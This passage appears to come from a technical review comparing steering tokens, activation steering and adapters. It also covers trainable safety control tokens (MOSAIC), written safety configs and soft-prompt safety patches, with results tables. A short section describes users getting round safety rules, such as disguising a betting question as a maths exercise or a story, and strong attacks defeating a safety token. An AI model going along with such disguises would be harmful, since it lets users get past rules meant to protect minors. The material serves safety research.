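| Written instructions | 90.7% | 71.8% | 83.7% | 54.0% |
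| Steering tokens | 90.9% | 76.9% | 83.1% | 59.5% |
| Hybrid | 92.2% | 76.3% | 87.9% | 62.9% |

Only written instructions come close to the tokens. The two methods tie on seen combinations, and the tokens lead by about five points on unseen ones. The hybrid is the least sensitive to order in triples, with a gap of 15.2 points between the best and worst orders, compared with 18.1 for instructions and 25.5 for the tokens. It also has the highest accuracy everywhere except on unseen pairs, where it about matches the tokens.

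### Other models and sizes

Radevski and colleagues compared tokens, instructions and the hybrid on seven more models. Each cell below gives accuracy on unseen pairs, then on unseen triples.

| Model | Instructions | Tokens | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 68.9 / 55.6 | 69.1 / 60.7 | 69.2 / 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.8 / 54.0 | 76.9 / 59.5 | 76.3 / 62.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 72.2 / 61.4 | 75.2 / 68.0 | 78.3 / 69.2 |
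| Llama3-3B | 66.7 / 33.8 | 69.3 / 33.9 | 74.9 / 43.4 |
| Llama3-8B | 67.8 / 40.2 | 67.0 / 39.5 | 76.3 / 52.9 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 53.2 / 32.5 | 53.2 / 35.5 | 53.5 / 37.2 |
| OLMo-7B | 56.8 / 30.9 | 56.9 / 28.4 | 60.9 / 37.5 |
| Gemma3-4B | 39.9 / 21.1 | 37.4 / 18.8 | 49.5 / 26.7 |

Tokens clearly beat instructions on triples for the three Qwen models and SmolLM3. On the Llama models, the two methods perform nearly equally, except that tokens have a small lead on pairs with Llama3-3B. Instructions do better on Gemma3-4B, and on OLMo-7B for triples. Averaged over the eight models, tokens lead by less than two points on triples.

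Even the tokens' lead over instructions on Qwen3-4B depends on the penalty weight used to train the composition token. At two of the four weights the researchers tried, the tokens did worse than instructions on unseen triples.

The hybrid beat instructions on every model, by 7.3 points on average for triples and by 12.7 on Llama3-8B. On that model, tokens did well on combinations that involved lettering but poorly on those with the 70-to-90-word limit, where instructions did better. The hybrid largely avoided the weaknesses of both methods. *AI Steerability 360* (2026), which describes a toolkit for combining steering methods, also reports that a combination can do better than its parts, in this case at balancing truthful and informative answers from a small Qwen model.

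The hybrid's gain may simply come from giving the model each demand twice. Radevski and colleagues don't report results for prompts that contain every instruction twice, in different wordings, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the trained vectors.

The averages above cover every order of the tokens or instructions. If a developer could always choose the best order, tokens would beat instructions by 1.8 to 12.6 points on unseen triples for all seven models with reported figures. They would also beat the hybrid on the Qwen models and SmolLM3. Like the earlier best-order figure for Qwen3-8B, these figures are somewhat optimistic.

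Among the Qwen models, the tokens' accuracy on triples falls slightly between 4 and 8 billion weights, then rises by 8.5 points at 14 billion. Accuracy with instructions changes in much the same way, so the tokens' lead stays between about five and seven points. Model size most clearly affects the hybrid's order gap for triples, which shrinks from 18.6 points to 12.4 and then 6.2 as the models get larger. Leading commercial systems may already follow several written instructions so well that tokens would add little.

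In one experiment on Qwen3-14B, tokens alone beat instructions with three behaviours (76.3 per cent against 70.6), but instructions beat tokens with JSON output as a fourth (64.4 per cent against 53.5). With four behaviours, the hybrid scores 67.5 per cent, only three points more than instructions, and has a larger order gap (25.5 points against 19.5). Written instructions are therefore the safer starting point for a developer with four or more demands.

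### Were the baselines fair?

The very low scores for CAA and LM-Steer are weak evidence about those methods in general, because both were designed mainly for soft traits such as sentiment, which an answer can show to a greater or lesser degree. To meet an exact word count, the model has to keep track of its progress and stop in time. Radevski and colleagues themselves call LM-Steer a poor fit for such constraints. On soft traits, activation steering can do better than a prompt. In *A Coin Flip Per Token*, steering at randomly chosen positions outperformed a carefully written prompt in five of six tests on toxicity, fear and sadness.

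The settings also put CAA at a disadvantage. Radevski and colleagues chose the multiplier of 3 by testing single behaviours and kept it for combinations, so the total steering strength grew with each added behaviour. The answers were mostly broken text, which suggests that the steering was too strong or applied in the wrong layer. In *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (2026), Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues applied CAA in every layer and tuned its strength for each trait. It scored 49.6 out of 100 on pairs of a language and a trait such as humour or formality, against 72.4 for prompting. The test was different and less demanding, but the scores show that CAA does not always fail when two vectors are combined.

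LM-Steer has a problem in the way the researchers combined behaviours. They added the $P$ matrices together and the $Q$ matrices together, and then multiplied the two sums:

$$(P_1 + P_2)(Q_1 + Q_2) = P_1Q_1 + P_2Q_2 + P_1Q_2 + P_2Q_1$$

The last two products mix the matrices of different behaviours, and their effect was never tested in training. For three behaviours there are six such products and only three useful ones. Adding $P_1Q_1$ and $P_2Q_2$ directly would leave these mixed products out. The paper also gives two different accounts of the loss used to train LM-Steer. In one passage it is the same self-distillation loss as for the tokens, and in another it is the ordinary loss for predicting the next word.

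Adapters are a more serious competitor. They do worse on unseen pairs of behaviours than on seen ones, but the merging procedure used no combinations, so every pair was equally new to it. The drop therefore doesn't support Radevski and colleagues' conclusion that adapters generalise poorly to new combinations. It must come from the four held-back behaviours themselves, which may be harder for adapters to learn or more fragile when merged.

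The comparison also favours the tokens because they are combined using a trained composition token, while the adapters have no trained equivalent. Without the composition token, tokens simply joined end to end do about as well as adapters on seen combinations, scoring 81.3 per cent against 81.5 on pairs and 59.6 against 58.4 on triples. On unseen combinations they still lead by 17 points for pairs and 16 for triples. So the tokens themselves have some advantage on the harder behaviours, but on the easier ones their lead over adapters comes almost entirely from training the composition token.

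Merging the adapters another way might narrow the difference. If DARE gave two adapters equal weights that added up to one, each would act at half its trained strength, or a third with three adapters. Radevski and colleagues don't give the weights. *First-Order Steering* (Kunda, Kurz and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work in which researchers combined adapters with high accuracy. It also lists several merging methods besides DARE and proposes adding a small trained correction for each combination of adapters, which would be a closer counterpart to the composition token.

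Radevski and colleagues don't report results on single behaviours for any of these three baselines, so we can't tell whether a baseline fails on a pair because of composition. An adapter for title case, for example, might also fail on its own.

Written instructions may be at a disadvantage too. The same ten templates for letter case have to fit lower case, upper case and title case, and two of them make little sense for title case. They tell the model to "make all letters title case" or to use only title case letters, although title case is a property of words. A developer would avoid such wordings, but the baseline drew them a fifth of the time. If the researchers tested every cross-category pair, title case occurs in 14 of the 45 unseen pairs, so the odd wordings could have lowered the instructions' score by at most about six points. The actual loss is probably smaller, since a model may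 well guess what such an instruction means. But the tokens lead by only 5.1 points on unseen pairs, and Radevski and colleagues report that combinations with title case contribute most to the tokens' gains.

### Newer ways of combining activation vectors

Activation steering has also improved beyond CAA. In *Beyond Linear Steering*, Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025) replace the fixed vectors with a small neural network that reads a model's internal state and scores it for each of several behaviours. Their method, K-Steering, calculates which small change to the state $a$ would raise the scores for the requested behaviours, and then makes that change:

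$$a' = a - \alpha \nabla_a \mathcal{L}(a)$$

The loss $\mathcal{L}$ falls as the scores for the requested behaviours rise, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. Because the direction of the step depends on the current state, the direction for a casual and empathetic tone need not be the sum of a casual vector and an empathetic one.

Oozeer and colleagues tested K-Steering on six conversational tones and ten debating styles. For both K-Steering and CAA, they tuned the strength separately for each combination, choosing the strongest push that left the text coherent. They measured how much each method raised the probability that a second network assigned to the requested behaviours. For single tones on an OLMo model, the probability rose by 0.37 with K-Steering and 0.11 with CAA. For three tones, it rose by only 0.09 with K-Steering and 0.04 with CAA.

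This measure may favour K-Steering, which works by raising the scores of a very similar network. To check, the researchers took the combinations where the two methods differed most and asked a language model to judge the text. Its choice of winner matched the measure's result in 10 of 15 cases, but in only 2 of the 5 that involved three behaviours. In tests by Gurgurov and colleagues, K-Steering scored 43.2, lower than CAA.

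*Steer2Adapt* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2026) combines vectors to improve a model's performance on a task. It starts with a few ready-made concept vectors, such as one for each of the "Big Five" personality traits, and searches for the best mixture using a handful of examples and no gradients. The search rewards a mixture for correcting wrong answers and penalises it heavily for spoiling right ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, the best mixture raised the programming score from 59.1 to 72.3. Across nine tasks and three models, the method scored highest in 18 of 27 cases, and the average improvement was 8.2 per cent. But each mixture serves a single goal, so these results don't show whether the method could make an answer meet several separate demands.

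The strongest recent results for meeting several demands come from Gurgurov and colleagues. They keep a fixed vector $d$ for each behaviour in each layer, and train a gate that sets its strength from the current state $h$:

$$h' = h + (w \cdot h + b)\,d$$

Only $w$ and $b$ change during training. The table gives average scores over nine models and 126 pairs, each made up of a language and another behaviour. The scores combine how well an answer shows the requested behaviours with how relevant it is to the question.

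| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Gates trained together | 82.5 |
| Second gate trained with the first one fixed | 78.3 |
| Written prompt | 72.4 |
| Gates trained separately | 64.8 |
| CAA | 49.6 |
| K-Steering | 43.2 |

As with steering tokens, training with both parts active removes much of the interference. But Gurgurov and colleagues retrain the gates for each combination, whereas a developer can train one composition token and use it for combinations outside its training data.

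Neither this study nor those on K-Steering and *Steer2Adapt* tested steering tokens. Gurgurov and colleagues cite Radevski and colleagues but left tokens out of their baselines, and the only activation steering method Radevski and colleagues tested was plain CAA. The claim that tokens work better than activation steering has therefore been shown only for an old and poorly tuned version of it. Nobody has yet compared tokens with jointly trained gates on the same demands.

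Steering tokens and activation steering may also be less different than their names suggest. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) treats a written prompt as a form of activation steering whose strength varies by position. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) prove that, under certain conditions, changing the state of one existing token can affect an attention head's output exactly as adding a prompt token would. The change gives the existing token a new key and value that combine the effects of both tokens. The proof covers one layer with everything else held fixed, and in their experiments the match generally became less accurate with more tokens. Still, it suggests that the fairest comparison for a steering token would be a trained vector added at the end of the prompt, rather than a constant vector added at every word of the answer.

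### How can a student outscore its teacher?

The tokens can do better than written instructions, which may seem odd because self-distillation trains them to imitate the model's response to those instructions. On seen pairs, where the composition token had a teacher, they mostly do no better. For six of the seven models with reported figures, the two methods score within about one point of each other, and on SmolLM3 the tokens score six points lower.

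The tokens' advantage on Qwen appears on unseen combinations, for which the composition token had no teacher. Training doesn't tie its accuracy on these combinations to that of the instructions, so it could be higher or lower. This makes the advantage possible but doesn't explain why it occurs on some models.

Any explanation is still conjecture. One possibility is that averaging over wordings would soften the effect of the odd templates for title case. The same averaging may also explain the small gains on single behaviours.

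The training text may also explain the tokens' lead. The larger Qwen3-30B wrote the answers, and it probably obeyed the instructions more often than the steered models would have. The teacher's probabilities during training were therefore mostly for how to continue good answers. When a small model follows instructions on its own, it may make an early mistake, such as starting a long list under a tight word limit, and then continue from there. A single vector cannot match the teacher in every situation, so training may have made it match the teacher on good answers at the expense of bad ones. If this explanation is right, having the small model write its own training answers should shrink the tokens' lead.

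### What each method requires

Steering tokens need much more preparation than written instructions, which only have to be typed. Radevski and colleagues trained tokens for fifteen behaviours on 750,000 generated answers, going through them twice, and used further answers for pairs of behaviours. They also had to calculate gradients through the whole language model, which jointly trained gates require too. CAA needs no gradients, and the search in *Steer2Adapt* needs only the model's answers to a few examples. K-Steering trains only its small network, but has to calculate that network's gradients again whenever it steers.

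Anyone who runs an open model can easily use a trained token by storing its vector as an extra row in the model's embedding table and giving it an unused token number. Activation steering requires access to the states between layers while the model runs, which *A Coin Flip Per Token* notes is unavailable for closed systems. Adapters need a program that can load them alongside the model. Radevski and colleagues ran their adapters in vLLM, an open inference program that can hold several at once.

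Developers cannot use a steering token through a hosted service that accepts only text, even if the service runs an open model and they have already trained a token for that model elsewhere. The provider would have to accept embeddings as input or let customers upload a modified embedding table.

For behaviours as simple as these, steering tokens save little running time. Three short instructions take up perhaps 15 to 20 prompt tokens, and about five steering tokens would replace them. The hybrid saves no time because it keeps the instructions. The case for training steering tokens therefore depends on accuracy, so a developer should first measure how often the model already obeys the written instructions. On unseen pairs with Qwen3-4B, adding steering tokens to the instructions raised accuracy by only 0.3 points.

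## How can safety rules be stored as tokens and switched on together?

An online service may have to apply different rules to different users of the same model. For example, it can suggest a wine to an adult, but perhaps not to a 15-year-old, and in some countries not to anyone. Developers usually train safety rules into a model's weights, so every user gets the same ones. MOSAIC (Peng and colleagues, March 2026) instead stores each rule in one to five control tokens and leaves the model's weights unchanged. The rules cover subjects such as alcohol and betting, which are lawful for some users but off limits for others.

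Most other safety tokens offer less choice. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Need One Single Token to Refine Safety Alignment*, train one token that helps a frozen model tell harmful requests from harmless ones that only sound harmful, but everyone gets the same setting. *Efficient Switchable Safety Control in LLMs via Magic-Token-Guided Co-Training* describes several modes that an operator can switch between, but they are trained into the model's weights. Peng and colleagues also mention learned prompt prefixes that patch a model's safety policy, and note that the work on these prefixes did not explore combining them.

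### Two rules for one user

Suppose a service has trained five control tokens for each of three rules, on alcohol, betting and fireworks. It uses the fireworks rule only in countries that ban private displays. When a 15-year-old from another country logs in, the service's program activates the first two rules by placing their ten vectors before the request:

$$[\mathbf{C}_{\text{alcohol}},\ \mathbf{C}_{\text{betting}},\ \mathbf{E}_x]$$

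| Request | 15-year-old | Adult with no active rules |
|---|---|---|
| Which wine goes with roast lamb? | Refusal | Answer |
| How do I bet on a horse race? | Refusal | Answer |
| How far away should I stand from a firework? | Answer | Answer |
| Why can't penguins fly? | Answer | Answer |

For the adult, the program adds nothing, so the model works as it did before. The 15-year-old cannot type or delete the vectors, because the service inserts them after the text arrives. The service still has to find out the user's age by other means. These rules can only add refusals, so leaving out the control tokens does not make the model answer a request that the original model refuses.

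The same ten rows must make the model refuse the question about wine but have almost no effect on its answer to the one about penguins. The control tokens come before the request, so their rows are the same every time, and any difference in how the model treats covered and uncovered requests must arise in the rows that follow.

### Training on combinations

Peng and colleagues used five categories, which have 31 non-empty subsets: 5 single rules, 10 pairs, 10 triples, 5 sets of four and the full set. Ten rules would have 1,023 non-empty subsets, and twenty would have more than a million. The researchers therefore limited the number of training examples for each number of active rules and drew subsets at random within that limit.

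Suppose the budget were 1,000 examples for each number of rules switched on at once. Five rules would then need 5,000 examples and ten rules 10,000, which is easily manageable. But with ten rules, the 252 different sets of five would share 1,000 examples, or about four each. As the collection of rules grows, the method relies more on tokens working in combinations that had few training examples.

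Each training example pairs a set of active rules $S$ with a request $x$. If one of the rules covers the request, the target is a fixed refusal $r$, and the loss is the usual one for predicting the next token:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{refuse}} = -\sum_t \ln p_S(r_t \mid x, r_{<t})$$

Here $p_S$ is the probability that the model gives with the control tokens in place, and $r_{<t}$ is the part of the refusal before position $t$. If no active rule covers the request, the target is the frozen model's own behaviour without control tokens, $p_0$, as it writes its answer $y$:

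$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}} = \sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_0(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\big\|\, p_S(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

The second loss is another form of self-distillation. Peng and colleagues call it counterfactual distillation because the teacher shows what the model would have done with the rules switched off. A weight $\lambda$ balances the two losses. Training changes only the control tokens.

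In an invented example, the frozen model starts its answer to a question about bread with "Sorry" 1 per cent of the time. If the control tokens raise this to 20 per cent, the KL divergence for the first word is about 0.18, treating all other words as one. If they raise it to 2 per cent, the divergence is only 0.003. The loss penalises a shift towards refusal even when the model would still usually answer. Peng and colleagues found this penalty more useful than extra examples of requests the model should answer. Once there were as many of these as requests it should refuse, adding more hardly reduced over-refusal.

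Results from a different method support using the model's own answers as a target. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained adapters for Qwen3-8B, also using the next-token loss on refusals and a KL divergence from the frozen model on harmless requests. In one comparison, replacing harmless answers from an outside source with Qwen3-8B's own answers cut over-refusal from 15.2 to 5.2 per cent on XSTest, a set of 250 safe requests that contain words or topics associated with harm.

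### Results on two Llama models

Peng and colleagues built a set of 3,000 requests and filtered it by hand. They used 1,800 for training, 600 for validation and 600 for testing. The defence success rate is the share of covered requests that the model refuses, and over-refusal is the share of uncovered requests that it fails to answer. GPT-5 judged the answers to uncovered requests and accepted only those that were direct, specific and complete, so the over-refusal rate may include vague answers that were not refusals.

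The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B with four rules active.

| Method | Defence success | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Five control tokens per rule | 100% | 1.8% |
| Fine-tuned adapter | 98.9% | 6.1% |
| Written instructions | 44.5% | 13.9% |

The tokens improve on the adapter mainly by reducing over-refusal, which matters in practice. If 50 of every 1,000 requests fell under an active rule, these rates would mean about 17 wrongful refusals with the tokens, 58 with the adapter and 132 with instructions. Of the 50 covered requests, the tokens would miss none, the adapter at most one and the instructions 28. Real services would probably see fewer wrongful refusals with all three methods, since most everyday requests have little to do with the rules.

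A small test can miss rare failures, even when the score is perfect. Even if all 600 test requests had fallen under an active rule, a perfect score would exclude only failure rates above about 0.5 per cent. A service with a million covered requests could still have thousands of failures.

Control tokens outperform written instructions by a wide margin, whereas Radevski and colleagues found a near tie for format and language on a Llama model of the same size. The training target probably explains much of the difference. Radevski and colleagues trained their tokens to imitate the model's response to an instruction, while control tokens learn from requests labelled with the correct decision and can therefore do far better than a model that only reads the rule. But this comparison is between a trained method and an untrained one. The adapter, which is also trained, is a fairer comparison, and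 it scores within about one point of the tokens on defence success.

#### Refusing is the easy part

A single control token per rule was enough for a defence success rate above 98 per cent, with over-refusal below 10 per cent. More tokens mostly reduced over-refusal. With two or three active rules, the model refused nearly all covered requests at every value of the weight $\lambda$ from 0.4 to 1.6, but over-refusal was lowest between 0.8 and 1.2. Peng and colleagues suggest that it is easier for the model to learn to refuse a whole category than to learn to do so while preserving its answers to other requests.

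MOSAIC's high defence success rates may be partly due to how easy a fixed refusal is to learn. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) retrained a Llama model to respond to harmful requests in one of three ways: with a fixed refusal, with a fixed but unrelated sentence, or with a safe reply written for each request. The model learned both fixed sentences almost perfectly within about 100 training steps, and also produced them for harmful requests outside its training data. It reproduced the individual replies much less closely. A fixed refusal is therefore learned much like any other constant string. The evidence for MOSAIC is indirect, because this experiment changed the model's weights.

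#### Why separate training fails

Peng and colleagues also trained each rule's tokens separately and then activated several sets together. Defence success fell to around 50 per cent with two rules and 33 per cent with three. They think one set of tokens suppresses the others. The figures fit this explanation well, because if each rule covered equally many requests, a model that followed only one rule would refuse half of the covered requests with two rules and a third with three.

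Without joint training, tokens for format and language worked together better than safety tokens did, probably because an answer can be both short and in French, whereas two refusal rules can require opposite responses to the same request. If the betting tokens are trained on questions about wine as examples of requests to answer, they learn to preserve answers that the alcohol tokens should prevent. Joint training removes this contradiction because it treats questions about wine as requests to answer only when the alcohol rule is off.

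MOSAIC trains its control tokens to work together directly, without a composition token, so the effect of one rule's tokens may depend on which other rules were in the training set.

#### Does over-refusal really fall as rules are added?

With five tokens per rule, over-refusal fell from 4.3 to 1.8 per cent on Llama-3.1-8B as the number of active rules increased, and from 8.4 to 2.9 per cent on Llama-3.2-3B. This is surprising because each added rule could cause more wrongful refusals. Peng and colleagues suggest that training on richer combinations helps the model distinguish more precisely between when to refuse and when to answer.

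The mix of requests in the test could also produce such a fall in over-refusal, which Peng and colleagues don't discuss. With one rule active, the model should still answer requests from the other four restricted categories, but with four rules active, only one such category remains. Suppose the test has 100 requests from each restricted category and 100 everyday ones, and the model wrongly refuses 10 per cent of the requests from restricted categories that no active rule covers and none of the everyday ones. With one rule active, it wrongly refuses 40 of 500 requests, or 8 per cent. With four active, it wrongly refuses 10 of 200, or 5 per cent, although its error rate on each kind of request hasn't changed. Separate over-refusal rates for each uncovered category would show how much of the improvement is real.

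#### Adding rules later

Laws change, so a service will need new rules after the first ones are in use. Peng and colleagues started with two categories and added others without retraining all the existing ones.

| Categories | Llama-3.1-8B: defence success | Over-refusal | Llama-3.2-3B: defence success | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial two | 99.8% | 4.3% | 99.3% | 3.3% |
| One added | 99.4% | 2.1% | 99.5% | 3.4% |
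| Two added at once | 99.6% | 2.3% | 99.4% | 3.6% |
| Two added in turn | 99.8% | 2.8% | 99.3% | 4.2% |

Defence success hardly changes in any of these tests. Over-refusal rises slightly on the smaller model when the two categories are added one after the other, and it could rise further over a long series of additions. The tests cover at most four categories, while written safety policies can be much longer. *SafePyramid* (2026), a benchmark for systems that check conversations against written policies, has 3,000 policies with 61,699 distinct rules, or about 20 per policy.

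### Requests close to the boundary

A good alcohol rule for minors would stop the model from recommending wine, but let it answer "My father drinks too much. Where can I get help?" Both requests are about alcohol, so a model that refuses based on subject alone would refuse both. Peng and colleagues don't test pairs like this, so their over-refusal rates could be low because the harmless requests they tested were on clearly different subjects.

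López-Ávila and colleagues tested an adapter meant to restrict political persuasion. It was supposed to refuse requests for propaganda or targeted manipulation but still answer factual questions about the same election. Training it on requests it should refuse, without any harmless ones, raised its refusal rate for restricted political requests from 9 to 85 per cent, but also raised over-refusal on XSTest from 2 to 74 per cent.

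They then wrote pairs of requests that shared a topic but differed in intent, one harmless and one harmful, and used some for training and others for testing. When trained without these pairs, the model refused 33 per cent of the harmless test requests. When trained with them, it refused only 4 per cent, while refusals of the harmful requests fell from 92 to 88 per cent. Similar pairs could be added to MOSAIC's data without changing its losses. Testing on such pairs would also show whether one to five vectors are enough to distinguish requests this similar.

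Adding a safety token may make a model refuse more harmless requests. In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a single safety embedding, SafeToken, for frozen models that write out their reasoning before they answer. On XSTest, the token raised over-refusal from 5.2 to 11.6 per cent on an 8-billion-weight DeepSeek model, from 13.2 to 37.2 per cent on a 7-billion-weight one, and from 1.6 to 11.2 per cent on Qwen3-8B. However, SafeToken was trained using only the next-token loss on example responses, without a term like MOSAIC's that keeps answers to harmless requests close to the frozen model's distribution.

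### Fixed refusals and determined users

MOSAIC's single refusal sentence is also a poor response to some requests its rules cover. A 15-year-old who asks how much vodka is dangerous may need a warning and an emergency number. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) compares training a model to refuse with training it to give whatever help it safely can. Compared with refusal training, training for safe help made answers safer on requests that could serve good or bad purposes, and about as safe on plainly harmless or malicious ones.

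Control tokens don't have to use the same refusal for every rule. *Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings* (2026), which trains soft prompts to separate safe from unsafe output, suggests an extension with a different action for each category, such as rewriting a toxic passage or admitting that the answer is unknown. Doing this in MOSAIC would create a new problem when rules are combined, because a request that falls under two active rules could require two conflicting responses. This conflict can't occur when both rules lead to the same refusal.

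Peng and colleagues also didn't test users who try to get round the rules, so MOSAIC's high scores on undisguised requests don't show how well its rules would hold against such users. A teenager might disguise a question about betting as a mathematics exercise or a scene in a story. Yang, Yu and colleagues found that SafeToken made models much safer on direct harmful requests but gave limited protection against strong attacks. They think such attacks may act earlier, on the model's assessment of whether a request is harmful. Control tokens depend on a similar assessment, because the model must recognise a request's subject before a rule can apply.

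The test requests were also generated by the same process as the training requests, so both sets probably share patterns of phrasing that are absent from real users' requests. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their dataset is small and may miss unusual cases, and that they did not test larger models. Both models they tested are Llama models.

### Would the tokens work better after the request?

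SafeToken directly compares positions, which the work on steering tokens does not do. Yang, Yu and colleagues trained the same kind of embedding in two positions with the same data and settings. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests from the StrongReject benchmark that led to an unsafe response.

| Model | No token | Token before the request | Token after the request |
|---|---|---|---|
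| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 37.3% | 41.9% | 2.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49.2% | 64.9% | 4.8% |

The token worked only when placed after the request. The researchers had found that a signal associated with refusal drops sharply in these models at the first word they generate, usually something like "Okay" or "Alright". A token at the end of the prompt acts at that point.

Yet MOSAIC's control tokens work before the request, and so does the single token of Yu and colleagues, who tested reasoning models too. Position alone therefore cannot explain why SafeToken failed there. Putting its token there made both models less safe than using no token, which suggests that the training went wrong, perhaps because settings that suit one position don't suit the other. A developer who wants to use control tokens with a reasoning model should try both positions and tune the training for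 each.

### Safety rules in words

*Controllable Safety Alignment* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2024) describes a method, CoSA, that has the same aim but uses written rules. The model is given a "safety config" in its system prompt, which describes in plain language what to allow and forbid. An authorised person, such as a safety expert at a games company, writes the config, and the model's provider reviews it. Ordinary users have access only to the resulting service, so they cannot change the rules.

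An unmodified model doesn't follow such configs reliably, so the researchers trained it to do so using CoSAlign. They sorted risks into eight categories, which gives 256 sets of allowed risks, and turned each set into text with ten templates. They built 122,000 pairs of better and worse responses, where a response counted as worse if it contained a forbidden risk or failed to address the request. Unlike MOSAIC, CoSAlign changes the model's weights, but afterwards an operator can write a new rule without further training.

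The rules can also be more detailed and more permissive. One config, for a games company, allows blood and dead bodies but forbids severed limbs. Another, for a book publisher in Arab and Islamic regions, forbids alcohol. When asked for a story about a character who opens a bar, a model trained with CoSAlign wrote about a woman who serves fresh juices, coffee and tea. MOSAIC's alcohol rule would probably produce a refusal, which suits some services but is useless to a publisher.

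The main measure, the CoSA-Score, is the average of $h \times f$ over all responses, where $h$ rates helpfulness from 0 to 1 and $f$ is 1 if the response obeys the config and −1 if it does not. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The unseen configs involve weapons, drugs and sexual content, three categories left out of training.

| | Helpful and safe | Helpful but unsafe | CoSA-Score |
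|---|---|---|---|
| Seen configs, config and five examples in the prompt | 28.6% | 1.8% | 0.217 |
| Seen configs, after CoSAlign | 52.0% | 5.2% | 0.408 |
| Unseen configs, config and five examples in the prompt | 20.2% | 3.0% | 0.141 |
| Unseen configs, after CoSAlign | 42.8% | 8.0% | 0.293 |

CoSAlign roughly doubles both the score and the share of responses that are helpful and safe, but it also nearly triples the share that are helpful and break the rules. That trade-off may suit a games company that finds ordinary models too restrictive, but probably not a service with a legal duty to keep betting advice from minors.

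These results are not directly comparable with MOSAIC's. A refusal scores zero for helpfulness, so it adds nothing to the CoSA-Score even when it is the right response, whereas MOSAIC's defence success rate counts only refusals. A fair test would use the same rules and requests for both methods, and report how often each breaks a rule and how often it withholds a permitted answer. A model trained with CoSAlign would also be a stronger baseline for control tokens than an ordinary Llama model with written instructions.

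### Adapters generated for each set of rules

*Compliance2LoRA* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) turns written policies into the weights of an adapter for the language model. A frozen network converts the text of each policy into a vector, and trainable attention layers merge the vectors of the active policies. Another network then generates the adapter's weights from the result. The operator can switch on any subset of policies without putting their text in the prompt.

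They compared this with writing the policies in the prompt and with training a separate model for each subset. The table shows figures for a DeepSeek model with 7 billion weights. The safety rate is the share of responses to harmful requests that a guard model classified as safe with all policies active.

| Method | Safety rate | Average tokens per request | Models for $n$ policies |
|---|---|---|---|
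| Written policies | 93.6% | 2,082 | 1 |
| Separate training | 97.0% | 633 | $2^n$ |
| Generated adapter | 97.6% | 577 | 1 |

The generated adapter is about as safe as a separately trained model and uses less than a third of the tokens that written policies need. The evidence on switching is less direct. Pathmanathan and Huang tested pairs of policies that they had never switched off together in training. With both off, the model mentioned them less often in its written reasoning. This shows that the switches affect its reasoning, but a model can stop mentioning a policy and still refuse. In some categories, such as violence, responses stayed safe with the policy off because the original model already refused those requests.

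MOSAIC's test is more demanding in this respect, because it measures refusals and over-refusals for the active set of rules. But neither Pathmanathan and Huang nor López-Ávila and colleagues included control tokens in their comparisons, so the strongest results for storing switchable safety rules as tokens still come from Peng and colleagues' own tests.

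## Can learned tokens replace safety retraining or a separate guard model?

MOSAIC's control tokens restrict a few subjects for some users. Trained embeddings might also make an unsafe model safer for all users. Developers usually do this by retraining the model or by adding a guard model, a second language model that checks each answer before the user sees it. Both take a lot of compute, so researchers have tried to train soft prompts that give similar results with less.

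### Patching a released model

Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Patching LLM Like Software*, imagine a vendor that has released a language model with known safety flaws. The vendor has built a safer version but isn't ready to release it. In the meantime, it can send customers a policy patch, a soft prompt of 50 embeddings that they place before every input. For Llama-2-7B, the patch contains about 200,000 numbers, equal to 0.003 per cent of the model's parameter count.

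The patch $P$ should make the released model $M$ behave like the safer version $M'$. This resembles self-distillation, but with the safer model as the teacher:

$$P^* = \arg\min_P\ \mathbb{E}_x\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{M'}(\cdot \mid x)\,\big\|\,\pi_M(\cdot \mid [P, x])\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt and $\pi$ gives a model's probabilities for the next token. Training only approximates this objective, in two stages.

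In the supervised stage, the safer model answers each prompt by choosing the most probable token at each step, and training adjusts the patch to make those answers more probable. These answers carry less information than the teacher's full set of probabilities, which self-distillation uses.

The second stage uses DPO, the preference loss that rewards a wider gap between a chosen and a rejected answer. The chosen answer comes from the safer model and the rejected one from the released model. Let $m$ be the logarithm of the chosen answer's probability divided by the rejected answer's, according to the patched model, and let $m'$ be the same quantity according to the safer model. The loss is

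$$-\ln \sigma\big(\beta(m - m')\big)$$

DPO normally uses the model from before training as its reference, but Arif and colleagues use the safer model. Training can take the patched model's preference for the chosen answer beyond the safer model's, because the push towards that answer is still at half its maximum strength when the two preferences are equal ($m = m'$). This may be why some patched models end up less toxic than the model they imitate.

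The researchers also filtered the pairs. For toxicity, they generated 25 answers to each prompt from each model and scored them from 0 to 1 with an automatic classifier. They chose the safer model's least toxic answer and kept it only if it scored no more than 0.5. The rejected answer's score had to differ from that answer's score by more than 0.3. These rules remove pairs whose answers are both toxic or too similar to help much in training the patch.

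Both stages were needed. After the supervised stage, the text was fluent but toxicity stayed close to its original level, and the patched model preferred the safer answer in only about half of the pairs. With the preference stage alone, toxicity fell but the text deteriorated badly.

When the patch started from the embeddings of a short safety instruction, 82 per cent of prompts led to no toxic output, compared with 34 per cent when it started from random numbers.

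### How much safer are the patched models?

To test for toxicity, Arif and colleagues used prompts from RealToxicityPrompts that tend to provoke toxic continuations. They generated five continuations for each prompt and counted the prompt as toxic if at least one continuation was toxic. They also measured perplexity, which is usually lower for more fluent text.

| | Released model | With written safety prompt | With patch | Safer model |
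|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, toxic prompts | 92.5% | 83.1% | 18.3% | 26.7% |
| Llama-3-8B, toxic prompts | 85.8% | 89.1% | 23.3% | 17.5% |
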